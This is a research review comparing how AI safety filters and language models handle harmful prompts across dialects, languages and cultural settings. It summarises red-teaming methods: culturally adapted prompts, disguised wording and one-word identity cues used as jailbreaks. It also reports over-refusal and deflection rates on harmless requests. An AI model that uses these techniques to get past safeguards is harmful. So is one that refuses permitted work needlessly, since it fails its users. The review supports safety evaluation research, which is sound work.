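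Separate filters can wrongly flag harmless prompts much more often in some dialects than in standard English. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators with prompts in standard English and five dialects. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American Language and 43.8% in Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans. It flagged Indian English about as often as standard English, and Jamaican English less often.

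OpenAI's moderation service had the opposite problem. It rarely flagged harmless prompts, but it caught only 30.0% of harmful ones in standard English and up to 4.6 percentage points fewer in dialect. It also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian (24.1%) than in standard German (31.9%).

The researchers also checked whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added typos to the standard English prompts until, by an automatic measure, the prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The typos barely changed how often the open filter flagged harmless prompts, so it seems to react to features of the dialects. But GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions and no native speakers checked them, so the filter may partly have been reacting to an exaggerated version of how people write.

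Post-training may also disadvantage dialect speakers. Haq and Saldías cite *Rejected Dialects* (2025) for evidence that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) attributes both kinds of filter error to systems that judge text by its surface features instead of its purpose. Making a filter less sensitive to a dialect would reduce false alarms but also leave the dialect's speakers less protected from real abuse.

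## Requests set in a local culture

Unlike a change of dialect or script, cultural adaptation changes the subject of a request by setting it in another country. Several studies have found that models give more harmful answers to adapted requests than to directly translated ones. But the adapted requests also tend to be more detailed and realistic, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from culture.

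### What a translation keeps

Suppose a tester takes an American's request for a false excuse to avoid jury duty and translates it into Thai. Thai courts have no juries, so hardly anyone in Thailand would ask for this. The closest equivalent may be an excuse to avoid the yearly lottery that selects young men for military service, but dodging the draft is a more serious offence than skipping jury duty. If the model responds differently to this version, the reason could be the change of country or the more serious offence.

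Laws also differ between countries. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flag burning, which is protected speech in some countries and a crime in others. A translated test request is still based on the law of the country it was written for.

Adaptations to a local culture differ in how much they change a request. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) replaced Social Security numbers with the Indonesian equivalent and pounds with kilograms, which barely alters a request. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned a request for a guide to cheating in online exams into one about how Ugandan schools cheat in two national exams, which changes who is cheating and the kind of exam as well as the setting.

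### Matched prompts in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer

CAGE is a method for adapting English test requests on a large scale. A language model reduces each request to its general intent, then writes a new version with details from local laws, news and online discussions. Kim and colleagues used it to build a Korean test set and compared this set with direct translations on four small open models. The average attack success rate across the models was 28% for the adapted prompts and 17% for the translations.

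In June 2026, Choi, Lim and Kim extended the method to four languages in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*. Both papers come mainly from the safety team at Datumo, a company in Seoul, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

For each language, the team produced 500 pairs of prompts, each with a translated and an adapted version of the same English request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, and experts in each language and culture reviewed the adapted ones. GPT-4.1 graded the replies of four open models.

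The adapted prompts had a higher attack success rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 percentage points on average. The smallest increase was 2.6 points and the largest 18.6. These are the averages over the four languages:

| Model | Translated prompts | Adapted prompts | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% | 52.9% | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.8% | 39.2% | 7.4 |
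| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 47.0% | 55.3% | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.5% | 32.5% | 15.0 |

The 16 results aren't independent, because all four models received the same prompts in each language. With 500 prompts of each kind, the smallest increases could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain average increases of 8 to 12 points in four languages.

Gemma handled the translated prompts most safely, but its attack success rate rose the most on the adapted ones. In Korean and Thai, Gemma had the lowest attack success rate on the translations, while Qwen had the lowest on the adapted prompts. A company that tested only with translations might therefore choose the wrong model for a Thai product.

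The prompts covered 12 categories of harm, which makes 48 combinations of category and language. The translations succeeded more often than the adapted prompts in only four of them. Adaptation lowered the success rate by 15.5 points for false information in Korean, 9.2 points for illegal activities in Khmer, 3.0 points for sensitive information about organisations in Korean, and 1.5 points for illegal activities in Japanese.

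In some other languages, adaptation sharply raised the rates for the same categories, by 20.3 points for false information in Thai and by 21.3 points for illegal activities in Korean. Choi and colleagues attribute such differences to each country's social conflicts, laws and online platforms. They may be right, but each language had only about 42 prompts per category, so a few unusual prompts could have produced some of the differences.

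GPT-4.1 also scored the prompts themselves. Cultural depth ran from 0 (no local context) to 3 (deeply rooted in local context), and plausibility from 0 to 5:

| Language | Depth, translated | Depth, adapted | Plausibility, translated | Plausibility, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.04 | 1.74 | 4.22 | 4.80 |
| Japanese | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.84 | 4.37 |
| Thai | 0.07 | 1.40 | 3.08 | 4.26 |
| Khmer | 0.15 | 2.51 | 4.49 | 4.88 |

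The depth scores confirm that the translations had almost no local context and the adapted prompts had a good deal, but they don't show that local context caused the harmful answers. The Thai prompts gained the least depth but had the largest increase in attack success rate, 11.8 points, while the Khmer prompts gained the most depth and had an increase of 8.5 points. Adapted Khmer prompts about illegal activities scored 2.93 for depth, close to the maximum, yet they succeeded less often than their translations.

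The plausibility scores are harder to interpret. The translations came from the same pool of English requests, but their average plausibility was 2.84 in Japanese and 4.49 in Khmer. GPT-4.1 may have applied the scale differently across languages.

### Refusals, harmful answers and deflections

TukaBench covers seven African languages, each with more than 10 million speakers, and has three main sets of harmful prompts. The translated set contains 100 requests from JailbreakBench, an English test set, and keeps their Western settings. For the adapted set, two native speakers moved the same 100 requests to African settings before translation. The local set contains 343 new requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English and translators then adjusted to suit the region where each language is spoken.

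GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as jailbroken (a harmful answer), refused or deflected. The labels are approximate, since they matched the human annotators' majority label on only 65% of the replies the annotators checked.

Akinode and colleagues compared 16 models in English and six of the African languages. On average, refusals fell from 78% in English to about 63% in the African languages, but harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%. Deflections, the third label, rose from 6% to 20% and accounted for nearly all of the drop in refusals.

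Individual models behaved very differently. These are averages over the three sets of prompts:

| Model | Language | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | English | 5.8% | 90.7% | 3.5% |
| | African languages | 9.3% | 83.1% | 7.6% |
| Grok-4 | English | 23.1% | 72.1% | 4.8% |
| | African languages | 9.0% | 78.7% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | English | 13.9% | 81.0% | 5.0% |
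| | African languages | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | English | 2.1% | 76.0% | 21.9% |
| | African languages | 2.4% | 53.6% | 44.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both refused far less often in the African languages. For Claude Haiku, harmful answers replaced half of the lost refusals. For Gemini, deflections replaced almost all of them, and the rate of harmful answers barely changed. GPT-5.2's results changed only a little. Grok-4 refused slightly more often and gave far fewer harmful answers, much like the English reversal that Zhang and colleagues found in other tests of Grok.

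Misunderstanding probably explains many of the deflections. On TukaBench's 100 harmless requests, which give a model little reason to be evasive, eight models deflected about 13% in English and 28% in the African languages. They also refused 48% in English and 40% in the African languages, so over-refusal was common in both.

But Gemini deflected 22% of harmful requests in English, more than twice the rate of any other model, and it is unlikely to have misunderstood that many. GPT-4.1 was instructed to count evasive and incomplete replies as deflections, so a reply that steers the user towards something safer without refusing gets the same label as one that misunderstands the request.

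Length limits can also make a reply seem less harmful. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* limited replies to 768 tokens, which cut off more of them in languages that need more tokens than English. On long role-play prompts, replies that weren't refusals were rated less harmful in other languages than in English. Llama 3.1 8B's average harmfulness score fell from 73 to 51 out of 100, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 73 to 55. The paper attributes this mainly to the models following the role-play less competently, not to safer behaviour.

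A model that deflects a request because it doesn't understand the language could either refuse or give a harmful answer once it understands better. Akinode and colleagues found some evidence on this by mixing English into the local prompts. Deflections fell in ten of the 12 models with complete results. In nine of those ten, the rate of harmful answers changed by less than four points, so the models mostly refused what they had deflected before. The exception was Gemini 3.1, whose deflections fell by 51 points while its harmful answers rose by 24. Its low rate of harmful answers in the African languages may therefore not last as its language skills improve.

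### Local and general prompts in Thai and Indonesian

Two other benchmarks compare local requests with general ones without pairing them. *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 Thai prompts. Just under half are translations from Do-Not-Answer, the English collection that LoDNA also used, and the rest concern Thai culture. The prompts about Thai culture consistently had a higher attack success rate than the translated ones.

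The two halves contain different kinds of requests, however. Annotators based some of the local prompts on a guide to Thai manners, and these involve breaches of etiquette. A model might answer them because it lacks the cultural knowledge to recognize the harm, which is a different failure from helping with fraud. Some other local prompts came from the safety training data of Typhoon2, a family of Thai models. Ukarapol and colleagues tested several Typhoon2 models, which may therefore look safer on the local prompts than they are.

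IndoSafety tested ten models in Indonesian and three of the country's regional languages. The clearest comparison is for Sailor2, a South-East Asian model that gave more unsafe replies than any other. Across four language varieties, 46% of its replies to region-specific prompts were unsafe, compared with 34% for general prompts. But two of the general categories had higher rates than the region-specific prompts, at 58% for misinformation and 51% for harms such as relying too much on a chatbot.

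These rates depend heavily on what counts as unsafe. A reply to a region-specific prompt can be marked unsafe for treating the supernatural as scientific fact, and a reply about misinformation for discussing something best left to a doctor or lawyer. The general prompts also had local content, since Azmi and colleagues had given them Indonesian names, terms and units. The 12-point difference is therefore poor evidence about the effect of a local setting.

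### Culture, detail and difficulty

If models fail because they don't know a culture, developers need safety examples from that culture. If they fail because the adapted prompts are more detailed, more detailed examples in any setting might help. The CAGE paper tries to separate these explanations, but the studies so far can't fully do so.

Kim and colleagues compared generic and detailed versions of the same requests in English and Korean. The detailed English prompts had an American or other Western setting, and both Korean versions had a Korean one. The attack success rates for plain requests were:

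| Model | English, generic | English, detailed | Korean, generic | Korean, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7% | 8.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 13.6% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 23.1% |

The researchers conclude that a lack of cultural knowledge is the main cause. Added detail made Llama safer in English but less safe in Korean, which wouldn't happen if detail always weakened refusals. EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, had nearly the same rate for detailed prompts in both languages.

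Their conclusion is too strong. Detail also raised the attack success rate of the other two models in English. In Korean, it raised the rate by 5 to 11 points even though the generic prompts already had a Korean setting. Adaptation raised the rate by about as much in the four-language study. EXAONE's similar rates may also partly reflect weak refusals in English, where it did worst of the three on detailed prompts.

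Another problem with the comparison between English and Korean is that it changes the language and the setting together. Llama's rise from 8.6% to 43.8% could come from either change or from their combination. The benchmark ROK-FORTRESS was designed to investigate this question.

Local names and places alone don't seem to make prompts much more effective. Kim and colleagues also made a version of the Korean prompts by putting local names and places into fixed sentence templates. Its average attack success rate was 18%, compared with 17% for direct translation and 28% for the full CAGE method.

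The four-language study is less controlled than the original CAGE comparison in one respect. CAGE first rewrites each English request to make it clearer and more complete. Kim and colleagues translated these improved versions, so both sides of their comparison benefited from the rewriting. Choi and colleagues translated the original requests. Their adapted prompts fitted the intended category of harm better than the translations did in all four languages, which may explain some of the 9.3-point increase.

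TukaBench offers a different kind of check, because its adapted and local prompts also exist in English. Averaged over nine models, the attack success rates were:

| Set of prompts | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench originals and their translations | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% |
| Locally written | 22.5% | 20.1% |

Adapting requests to an African setting raised the rate by 11 points in English but only 5 in the African languages. Models can therefore become less safe even when only the setting of a request changes. Once the setting was African, switching from English to an African language made little further difference on average.

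The African setting may not be the cause of the higher success rate. Akinode and colleagues describe the adapted prompts as richer than the originals and not directly equivalent to them. JailbreakBench has also been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its exact requests. In that case, almost any new version would succeed more often, including one that moved the request from Chicago to Boston. A control set of equally detailed prompts with new Western settings would help rule out both explanations.

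The researchers put the local prompts through an additional filter before translation, removing those that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which raises the measured attack success rate. It probably raises the English rate most, because GPT-5.2 may refuse the same prompts in another language. The topics also differ, with physical harm and fraud making up 59% of the local set. The 22.5% and 20.1% are therefore weak evidence of how models would respond to typical harmful requests from African users.

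Adapted prompts can be useful in testing even if they aren't more effective than translations. Neuwinger and colleagues use them to broaden coverage "rather than as a stronger attack", because they reveal failures that translation alone misses. A model could give harmful answers to 5% of translated prompts and 5% of adapted ones but fail on different requests in each set. A developer who tested only the translations would then miss the failures on the adapted prompts.

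## Separating language from cultural setting in Korean and English

A Korean prompt about a Korean institution differs from an English prompt about an American one in both language and cultural setting. To separate the two effects, testers also need a Korean prompt about the American institution and an English prompt about the Korean one.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with all of these versions. The models' answers were less harmful on average when the setting was Korean, although the researchers, from the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, had expected a Korean setting to weaken the models' safeguards. Switching the language to Korean reduced harm even more. Other Korean studies have found the opposite, partly because they used different prompts and models.

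### Tasks, versions and models

The benchmark has 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety:

| Subject | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | 389 |
| Crime and fraud | 382 |
| Political violence and terrorism | 370 |
| Sensitive military and infrastructure information | 94 |

Each task has a harmful prompt, a harmless counterpart in similar words, and a list of up to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the reply. Red-teaming experts wrote 496 of the tasks for this benchmark. The other 739 come from FORTRESS, an earlier English-language benchmark.

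Of the 1,235 tasks, 565 have no local references, so they exist only in English and Korean versions. The other 670 mention particular places, institutions or events and exist in all four combinations of language and setting. Native Korean speakers prepared the Korean versions without AI tools. To change the setting, they replaced each American reference, such as a federal agency, with a Korean one of similar role and scale, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

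Five of the models are closed, available only through their developers' services: GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five are large open models: DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3. The other four come from Korean companies and specialise in Korean: K-EXAONE, HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2 and Solar Open.

### Measuring the two effects

An attack success rate counts a reply as either harmful or not. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure how harmful it was. Three model judges answered each task's questions by majority vote, and each question had a weight from 1 to 3. Generic information had a weight of 1, while information that could directly enable serious harm had a weight of 3. The risk of one reply is:

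risk = total weight of the questions answered "yes" / total weight of all the questions

A refusal has a risk of zero. If a task has three questions with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the judges answer "yes" to the first two, the risk is 3/6, or 0.5. The tier-weighted risk score is the average risk over all tasks, multiplied by 100.

The linguistic drop is the score in English minus the score in Korean. The contextual drop is the score with an American setting minus the score with a Korean one, averaged over the two languages. Both are positive when the Korean version is less harmful. The four risk scores in this table are invented:

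| | American setting | Korean setting | Drop from changing the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Korean | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| Drop from changing the language | 12 | 8 | |

The contextual drop here is 4 points, the average of 6 and 2. The linguistic drop is 12 points with an American setting and 8 with a Korean one, for an average of 10. For their main linguistic result, Lee and colleagues used only the 565 tasks without local references. That set has one score per language, so the drop is simply the difference between the two scores.

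The paper is inconsistent about the contextual drop. Its formula averages over both languages, but its results section describes a comparison in English only. In the invented example, using only English would change the answer from 4 to 6.

### Less harmful answers in Korean

The real scores ranged from about 6 for the safest model to 51 for the least safe. On average, the linguistic drop was 10.2 points and the contextual drop was 4.5. On the tasks without local references, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean, all except Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro. A Korean setting lowered the scores of all 14 models when the prompts were in English, and of 11 when the prompts were in Korean.

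Mistral Large 3 had the largest linguistic drop, at 28 points. K-EXAONE had the largest contextual drop, at 12 points, which is surprising for a model built in Korea. Both drops appeared in all four subject areas. The linguistic drop was smallest for weapons (7.9 points) and largest for sensitive information (12.9).

The result doesn't seem to depend on the unusual score, since the linguistic drop remained when the researchers counted any reply with at least one "yes" as harmful. The judges agreed less closely with human graders on translated Korean than on English, but human grades on a sample of tasks also showed a drop in all five models checked. Only two of those drops were statistically significant.

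Despite the average drop, some prompts were less safe in Korean. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which a model answered a prompt in one language and refused it in the other. The model refused the Korean version in 711 and the English version in 336, so Korean was the less safe language in about a third of these cases.

### Two models with overlapping effects

In the invented table, switching to Korean lowers the score by 12 points with an American setting but by only 8 with a Korean one. The 4-point difference is the interaction between language and setting. It would be zero if their effects simply added up.

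Two Korean models showed a clear interaction between language and cultural setting, K-EXAONE (7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (7.0 points). In both, switching to Korean reduced harm much less when the prompt already had a Korean setting. Lee and colleagues suggest that the language and the local names may both signal "Korea" to the model, so the second adds little to the first.

For these two models, a test that only translates American prompts would overstate the benefit of switching to Korean by 7 or 8 points for prompts about Korea. Korean users presumably write mostly prompts of this kind.

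The interaction doesn't seem to be a general property of Korean models. HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open had small interactions in the other direction, and neither was statistically significant. Llama 4 Maverick had an interaction of 5.6 points, but it didn't pass the stricter threshold the researchers used because they were testing 14 models at once. Ten of the 14 interactions were positive, which could easily happen by chance.

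### The same requests without the disguise

Most of the harmful prompts used wording designed to get past a model's refusals. To test whether the Korean effect depended on that wording, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite every prompt as one or two plain sentences with the same harmful aim, and people reviewed the results. The compliance rate on these rewritten prompts, meaning the share that a model didn't refuse, averaged 9.6%.

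This table shows how far compliance fell when the plain requests were in Korean instead of English. A negative number means that it rose:

| Models | Fall in compliance (points) |
|---|---|
| Five closed models | 4.5 |
| Five large open models | −6.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 15.0 |
| Kanana 2 | 7.1 |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open | close to 0 |
| All 14 models | 0.9 |

The drop in the average effect of Korean from 10 points to 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the effect shrank, because the 10 points are a fall in the amount of harmful content and the 0.9 is a fall in the share of requests answered.

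Refusal rates for the original prompts allow a fairer comparison. With the disguised wording, switching to Korean raised refusals by 4.7 points in closed models and 3.3 in open ones. With plain requests, it raised refusals by 4.5 points in closed models but lowered them by 6.0 in open ones. The tasks in the two comparisons may not match exactly, but removing the disguise seems to have barely changed the effect of switching to Korean in closed models and to have reversed it in open ones.

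On plain requests, the open models therefore show the familiar pattern of translation weakening refusals, but the closed models still refused more often in Korean. Zhang and colleagues found a similar English reversal in other tests, though in different models. Their clearest case was Grok, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

### Prompts tuned in English

One explanation is that the disguises were made for English. The red-teamers refined their prompts by testing them repeatedly on GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. A prompt that succeeds after many attempts may depend on a particular phrase or the sound of an American reference, and a good translation can lose that effect while keeping the meaning. Translation into any language would then probably cause some drop.

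The results for plain requests support this explanation for open models, because Korean no longer seemed to provide protection once the disguise was removed. The contextual drop could have a similar cause, since the original prompts were also refined with American names in them.

CAGE, the Korean study by Kim and colleagues, provides some indirect support. Besides plain requests, it tested two automated attack methods that refine each prompt against the target model, so the Korean prompts were refined as well as the English ones. The detailed Korean prompts still succeeded more often than the detailed English ones in all three models. The gap was 23 to 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 10 to 16 for Gemma 2 9B and 2 to 6 for EXAONE 3.5. But these are small models from 2024, and the Korean and English prompts differed in cultural setting as well as language.

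Lee and colleagues didn't run a stronger test, in which Korean red-teamers would write prompts in Korean, refine them on the same models and then translate them into English. If those prompts worked better in Korean, tuning would explain much of the original drop. If they still worked better in English, the models would have to be responding differently to Korean.

### General caution in Korean

The other explanation is that models are more careful with anything Korean, whether or not it is harmful. The harmless counterparts make it possible to check. The table gives the refusal rates for the disguised prompts and their counterparts, and its first two rows include the tasks without local references:

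| Version | Closed, harmful | Closed, harmless | Open, harmful | Open, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original setting | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean, original setting | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

The closed models refused twice as many harmless requests in the fully Korean version as in the original. Their refusal rate for harmful requests rose by about the same number of percentage points, so they were no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap between the two rates was 54.2 points in the original version and 53.5 in the fully Korean one.

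These rates probably overstate how often a Korean speaker would be refused unnecessarily, because the harmless prompts were deliberately written to be borderline. The classifier also counted off-topic replies as refusals, so some of the extra refusals in Korean may be misunderstandings.

Caution can't explain the whole drop. When Lee and colleagues left out all refusals, the average linguistic drop was still 9.9 points and was significant in 12 of the 14 models, so the models gave less harmful content in Korean even when they answered. The answered prompts may not be the same in both languages, since a model can refuse one version and answer the other. But in open models Korean raised refusals by only about 3 points, too little to produce most of their 13.7-point drop.

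Less detailed answers in Korean are an unlikely explanation for the linguistic drop. The Korean replies had fewer than half as many characters as the English ones, but a Korean character stands for a whole syllable, and the same replies were longer in tokens. Weak Korean is also an unlikely explanation for HyperCLOVA X and K-EXAONE, which specialise in the language. Among the prompts they answered, their linguistic drops were 19.0 and 14.8 points, both above the average.

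The researchers also looked at the reasoning that some models write before they reply. A Gemini model judged that the reasoning, but not the reply, showed awareness of the manipulation in 36.8% of cases where a model had answered in English and refused in Korean, and in 20.5% of cases where it had answered in Korean and refused in English. Lee and colleagues suggest that models act on such awareness more reliably in Korean, but they didn't test this experimentally, and the pattern could have other causes.

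General caution better explains the extra refusals in closed models, because they also occur with plain requests and harmless ones. Tuned prompts better explain the results for the large open models. Neither fully explains why closed models such as the two Claudes also gave less harmful answers in Korean when they did answer, although a disguise that works less well in translation could have that effect too.

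The Korean models don't fit a single explanation. Solar Open had a low risk score but refused about 19% of harmless requests, more than any other model. The other three Korean models refused few harmless requests but had above-average risk scores. The paper concludes that Korean models consistently balance safety and usefulness well, but these results don't support that.

### Why other Korean studies point the other way

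In CAGE, Korean prompts succeeded more often when they were adapted to Korea than when they were directly translated. Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *KSAFE-MM*, also reported more harmful answers in a Korean setting. This second team, from Korea University and the telecoms company KT, tested 12 models that accept images as well as text. The three studies differ in almost every part of their design:

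| | ROK-FORTRESS | CAGE | KSAFE-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, mostly large, open and closed | Small open models | 12, mostly open, including some small closed ones |
| Input | Text | Text | Text and images |
| Prompts | By people, in English first | By a language model, using Korean sources | By language models, partly from Korean sources |
| Subjects | Security and crime | 12 broad categories | 11 broad categories |
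| Scoring | Weighted amount of harm | Harmful or not | Harmful if either of two judges objects |

Scoring can't explain much of the disagreement, because the linguistic drop remained when Lee and colleagues switched to a yes-or-no measure.

The choice of subjects is also an unlikely cause, because the same broad subject gave opposite results. All three studies cover crime. In ROK-FORTRESS, both drops appeared for crime, but in the later four-language study that used the CAGE method, adapting prompts about illegal activities to Korea sharply raised the attack success rate. However, the four-language study had few prompts per category, and the specific requests differed between the two studies.

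How the researchers changed the setting matters more. Lee and colleagues replaced only names and institutions, while the full CAGE method rewrites the whole request. When Kim and colleagues tested plain requests, the full method raised the average attack success rate by 11 points over direct translation, but fixed templates with local names and places made almost no difference. Changing little besides the names therefore led to a small decrease in Lee and colleagues' study and almost no change in Kim and colleagues'. The large increase in CAGE appears only when the prompts also become more detailed.

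The results of KSAFE-MM and ROK-FORTRESS conflict less than they first appear to. KSAFE-MM's main comparison changes language and setting together: English prompts had an attack success rate of 29.4%, and Korean prompts adapted to a Korean setting had 38.2%. KSAFE-MM also compares adapted prompts with plain Korean translations, but only in one model and on a sixth of the prompts. There, adaptation raised the rate from 37.4% to 40.1%. If that is typical, most of the increase in the main comparison came from the language.

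KSAFE-MM also has a separate set of prompts about Korean social issues and history. Across the 12 models, the average attack success rate was 30.9% on this set and 37.9% on the general prompts. The Korean set had the lower rate under all four ways of combining the judges' decisions, even though most of its prompts used wording designed to get past refusals. The team rightly doesn't treat this as the effect of a Korean setting, since the two sets have different topics, images and question formats. But the lower rate means the benchmark as a whole doesn't show that Korean subjects make models less safe.

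The images could also have affected the results. KSAFE-MM has no text-only version of its prompts, so its data can't show how much the images contributed.

The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement about language. Lee and colleagues reran the 2023 MultiJail test on 13 models. The rate of unsafe replies was higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones by 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.4 points for EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, both of which are among the small models in CAGE. The difference was less than one point for GPT-5.2, o4-mini and the two Claude models. It was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, although Lee and colleagues say the difference was below one point for Google's models too. Korean is in the medium tier in this test, so these gaps are only indirect evidence about Korean.

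Other results from open models also suggest that Korean doesn't always make a model more careful. Government AI safety institutes, including South Korea's, jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, using human graders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. Neuwinger and colleagues found that three open models gave harmful answers to 16.6%, 30.7% and 38.6% of requests translated into Korean, before additional safety training brought the rates below 3%.

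Vij and colleagues also noticed that models tend to avoid a direct "no" in Korean, where it can seem impolite. A grader that looks for blunt refusals could therefore miss indirect ones in Korean and make a model look less safe than it is. The ROK-FORTRESS classifier had instructions to count indirect refusals, so it should be less prone to this error.

The studies' findings on language are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Korean usually makes open models less safe on plain requests, both in ROK-FORTRESS and in the other studies. The clearest evidence of greater caution in Korean comes from large closed models, which the main CAGE experiments didn't include.

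The effect of the setting is less certain. For the plain requests, Lee and colleagues report an average effect of language but not of setting, so it isn't clear whether the contextual drop also depends on the disguised wording. No one has run the CAGE and ROK-FORTRESS prompts on the same models, which would show whether the opposite results come mainly from the prompts or from the models.

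## Stereotypes about groups and national narratives

A model that is fluent in a language can still treat people unequally in it, because its training text contains stereotypes and official propaganda. Whether it refuses a request can depend on which group the request attacks, who seems to be asking and who will read the answer. The slant of a political answer can depend on the language of the question. Most studies show only that models behave unequally. A few also exploit this behavior deliberately, and hardly any can determine whether it comes from pretraining or from safety training.

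### One word about the person asking

Lee and Seong (2024), in *BiasJailbreak*, tested whether bias could work as a jailbreak, using a method they first called PCJailbreak. They sent nine models the same harmful requests, changing only one word describing the person asking. Each model had supplied its own words in pairs, such as "wealthy" and "impoverished".

All nine models answered more often when the word named a marginalised group than when it named a privileged one. The gap ranged from 3.0 percentage points in Qwen2 to 12.8 in GPT-4o, which answered 54.7% of requests naming marginalised groups and 41.9% of those naming privileged groups. The paper's best-known figures are larger, but each compares a single pair of words in GPT-4o. The difference was 20% between "non-binary" and "cisgender" and 16% between "black" and "white".

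These numbers are rough. A reply counted as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so some successes may have been harmless replies. The result also depended on the requests. Llama 2 had a gap of 8.8 points on one test set and 2.8 on another.

Lee and Seong also added the words to an existing attack, which raised its successes from 98 to 100 out of 100 on one model and from 95 to 99 on another. The attack already succeeded so often that these gains are weak evidence of a useful exploit. They attribute the bias mainly to safety training, but concede that it could come from pretraining or from a developer's standing instructions to the model. They didn't test any model before its safety training.

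Their proposed defence is an extra instruction that tells the model to correct for bias. It adds almost nothing to the running time. The table shows how often three models gave an answer before and after:

| Model | Marginalised words, before | After | Privileged words, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Phi-mini | 43.9% | 42.1% | 38.3% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2 | 19.7% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 19.0% |

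The instruction narrowed the gap in all three models, but only Llama 2 became safer. In the other two, one rate fell and the other rose by about as much, and in Qwen2 the gap reversed. Making a model fairer doesn't necessarily make it refuse more harmful requests. Lee and Seong didn't report how the instruction affected harmless requests.

### The group that a request attacks

The closest newer studies vary the target of the request instead of the person making it. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) turned 800 harmful English requests into templates and filled each with 41 groups in turn. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

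The models generally refused more often when the target was a group that has faced discrimination. Among religions, every model refused requests against Jews and Muslims most often. Among nationalities, refusal rates for requests against Mexicans were always in the top three, while those for Americans, Canadians and French people were consistently near the bottom. The one exception was gender in GPT-4o, where the differences weren't significant.

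This result is broadly compatible with Lee and Seong's, although the two seem to conflict at first. Safety training that teaches consideration for marginalised people could make models both more willing to help them, as Lee and Seong found, and less willing to harm them, as this study found, but neither study compared models before and after that training.

Khorramrouz and Levy also demonstrated a deliberate exploit, though only in Llama. An indirect attack that began with less protected groups produced harmful text about groups that the model had refused to attack when asked directly. One annotator judged 94% of 500 attempts successful, and another judged 85% successful. But the attack also changed the form of the request, so it might have worked even if the model had protected every group equally.

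In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with almost 44,000 adversarial prompts in English and Portuguese aimed at 16 groups. Across 14 models, they found differences of up to 42% between groups within a single model. Qwen3 32B, for example, resisted 31% of the English attacks on Black people but only 7% to 8% of those on people with disabilities.

In both studies, models protected Mexicans relatively well. The results differ for Chinese people, who had little protection in the newer test but were among the nationalities that GPT-4o protected most in the older one. Part of the reason may be that Brito and colleagues built their prompts from existing hate speech, with different texts for each group, so some of the gaps they found could come from how extreme or explicit those texts were. Khorramrouz and Levy avoided this problem by changing only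 the group.

Brito and colleagues conclude that the gap between groups is wider in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 6.2 at 32 billion. However, the small model resisted only 2% of attacks, which left almost no room for groups to differ. The even smaller Llama 3.2 1B resisted 36% and had a spread of 5.9 points, so size isn't the only factor.

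In Portuguese, the groups ranked similarly, but the differences between them were about half as large. The researchers suspect that models learned American sensitivities mainly through English. This is plausible, but the Portuguese prompts came from a separate collection of hate speech, which could also explain the smaller differences.

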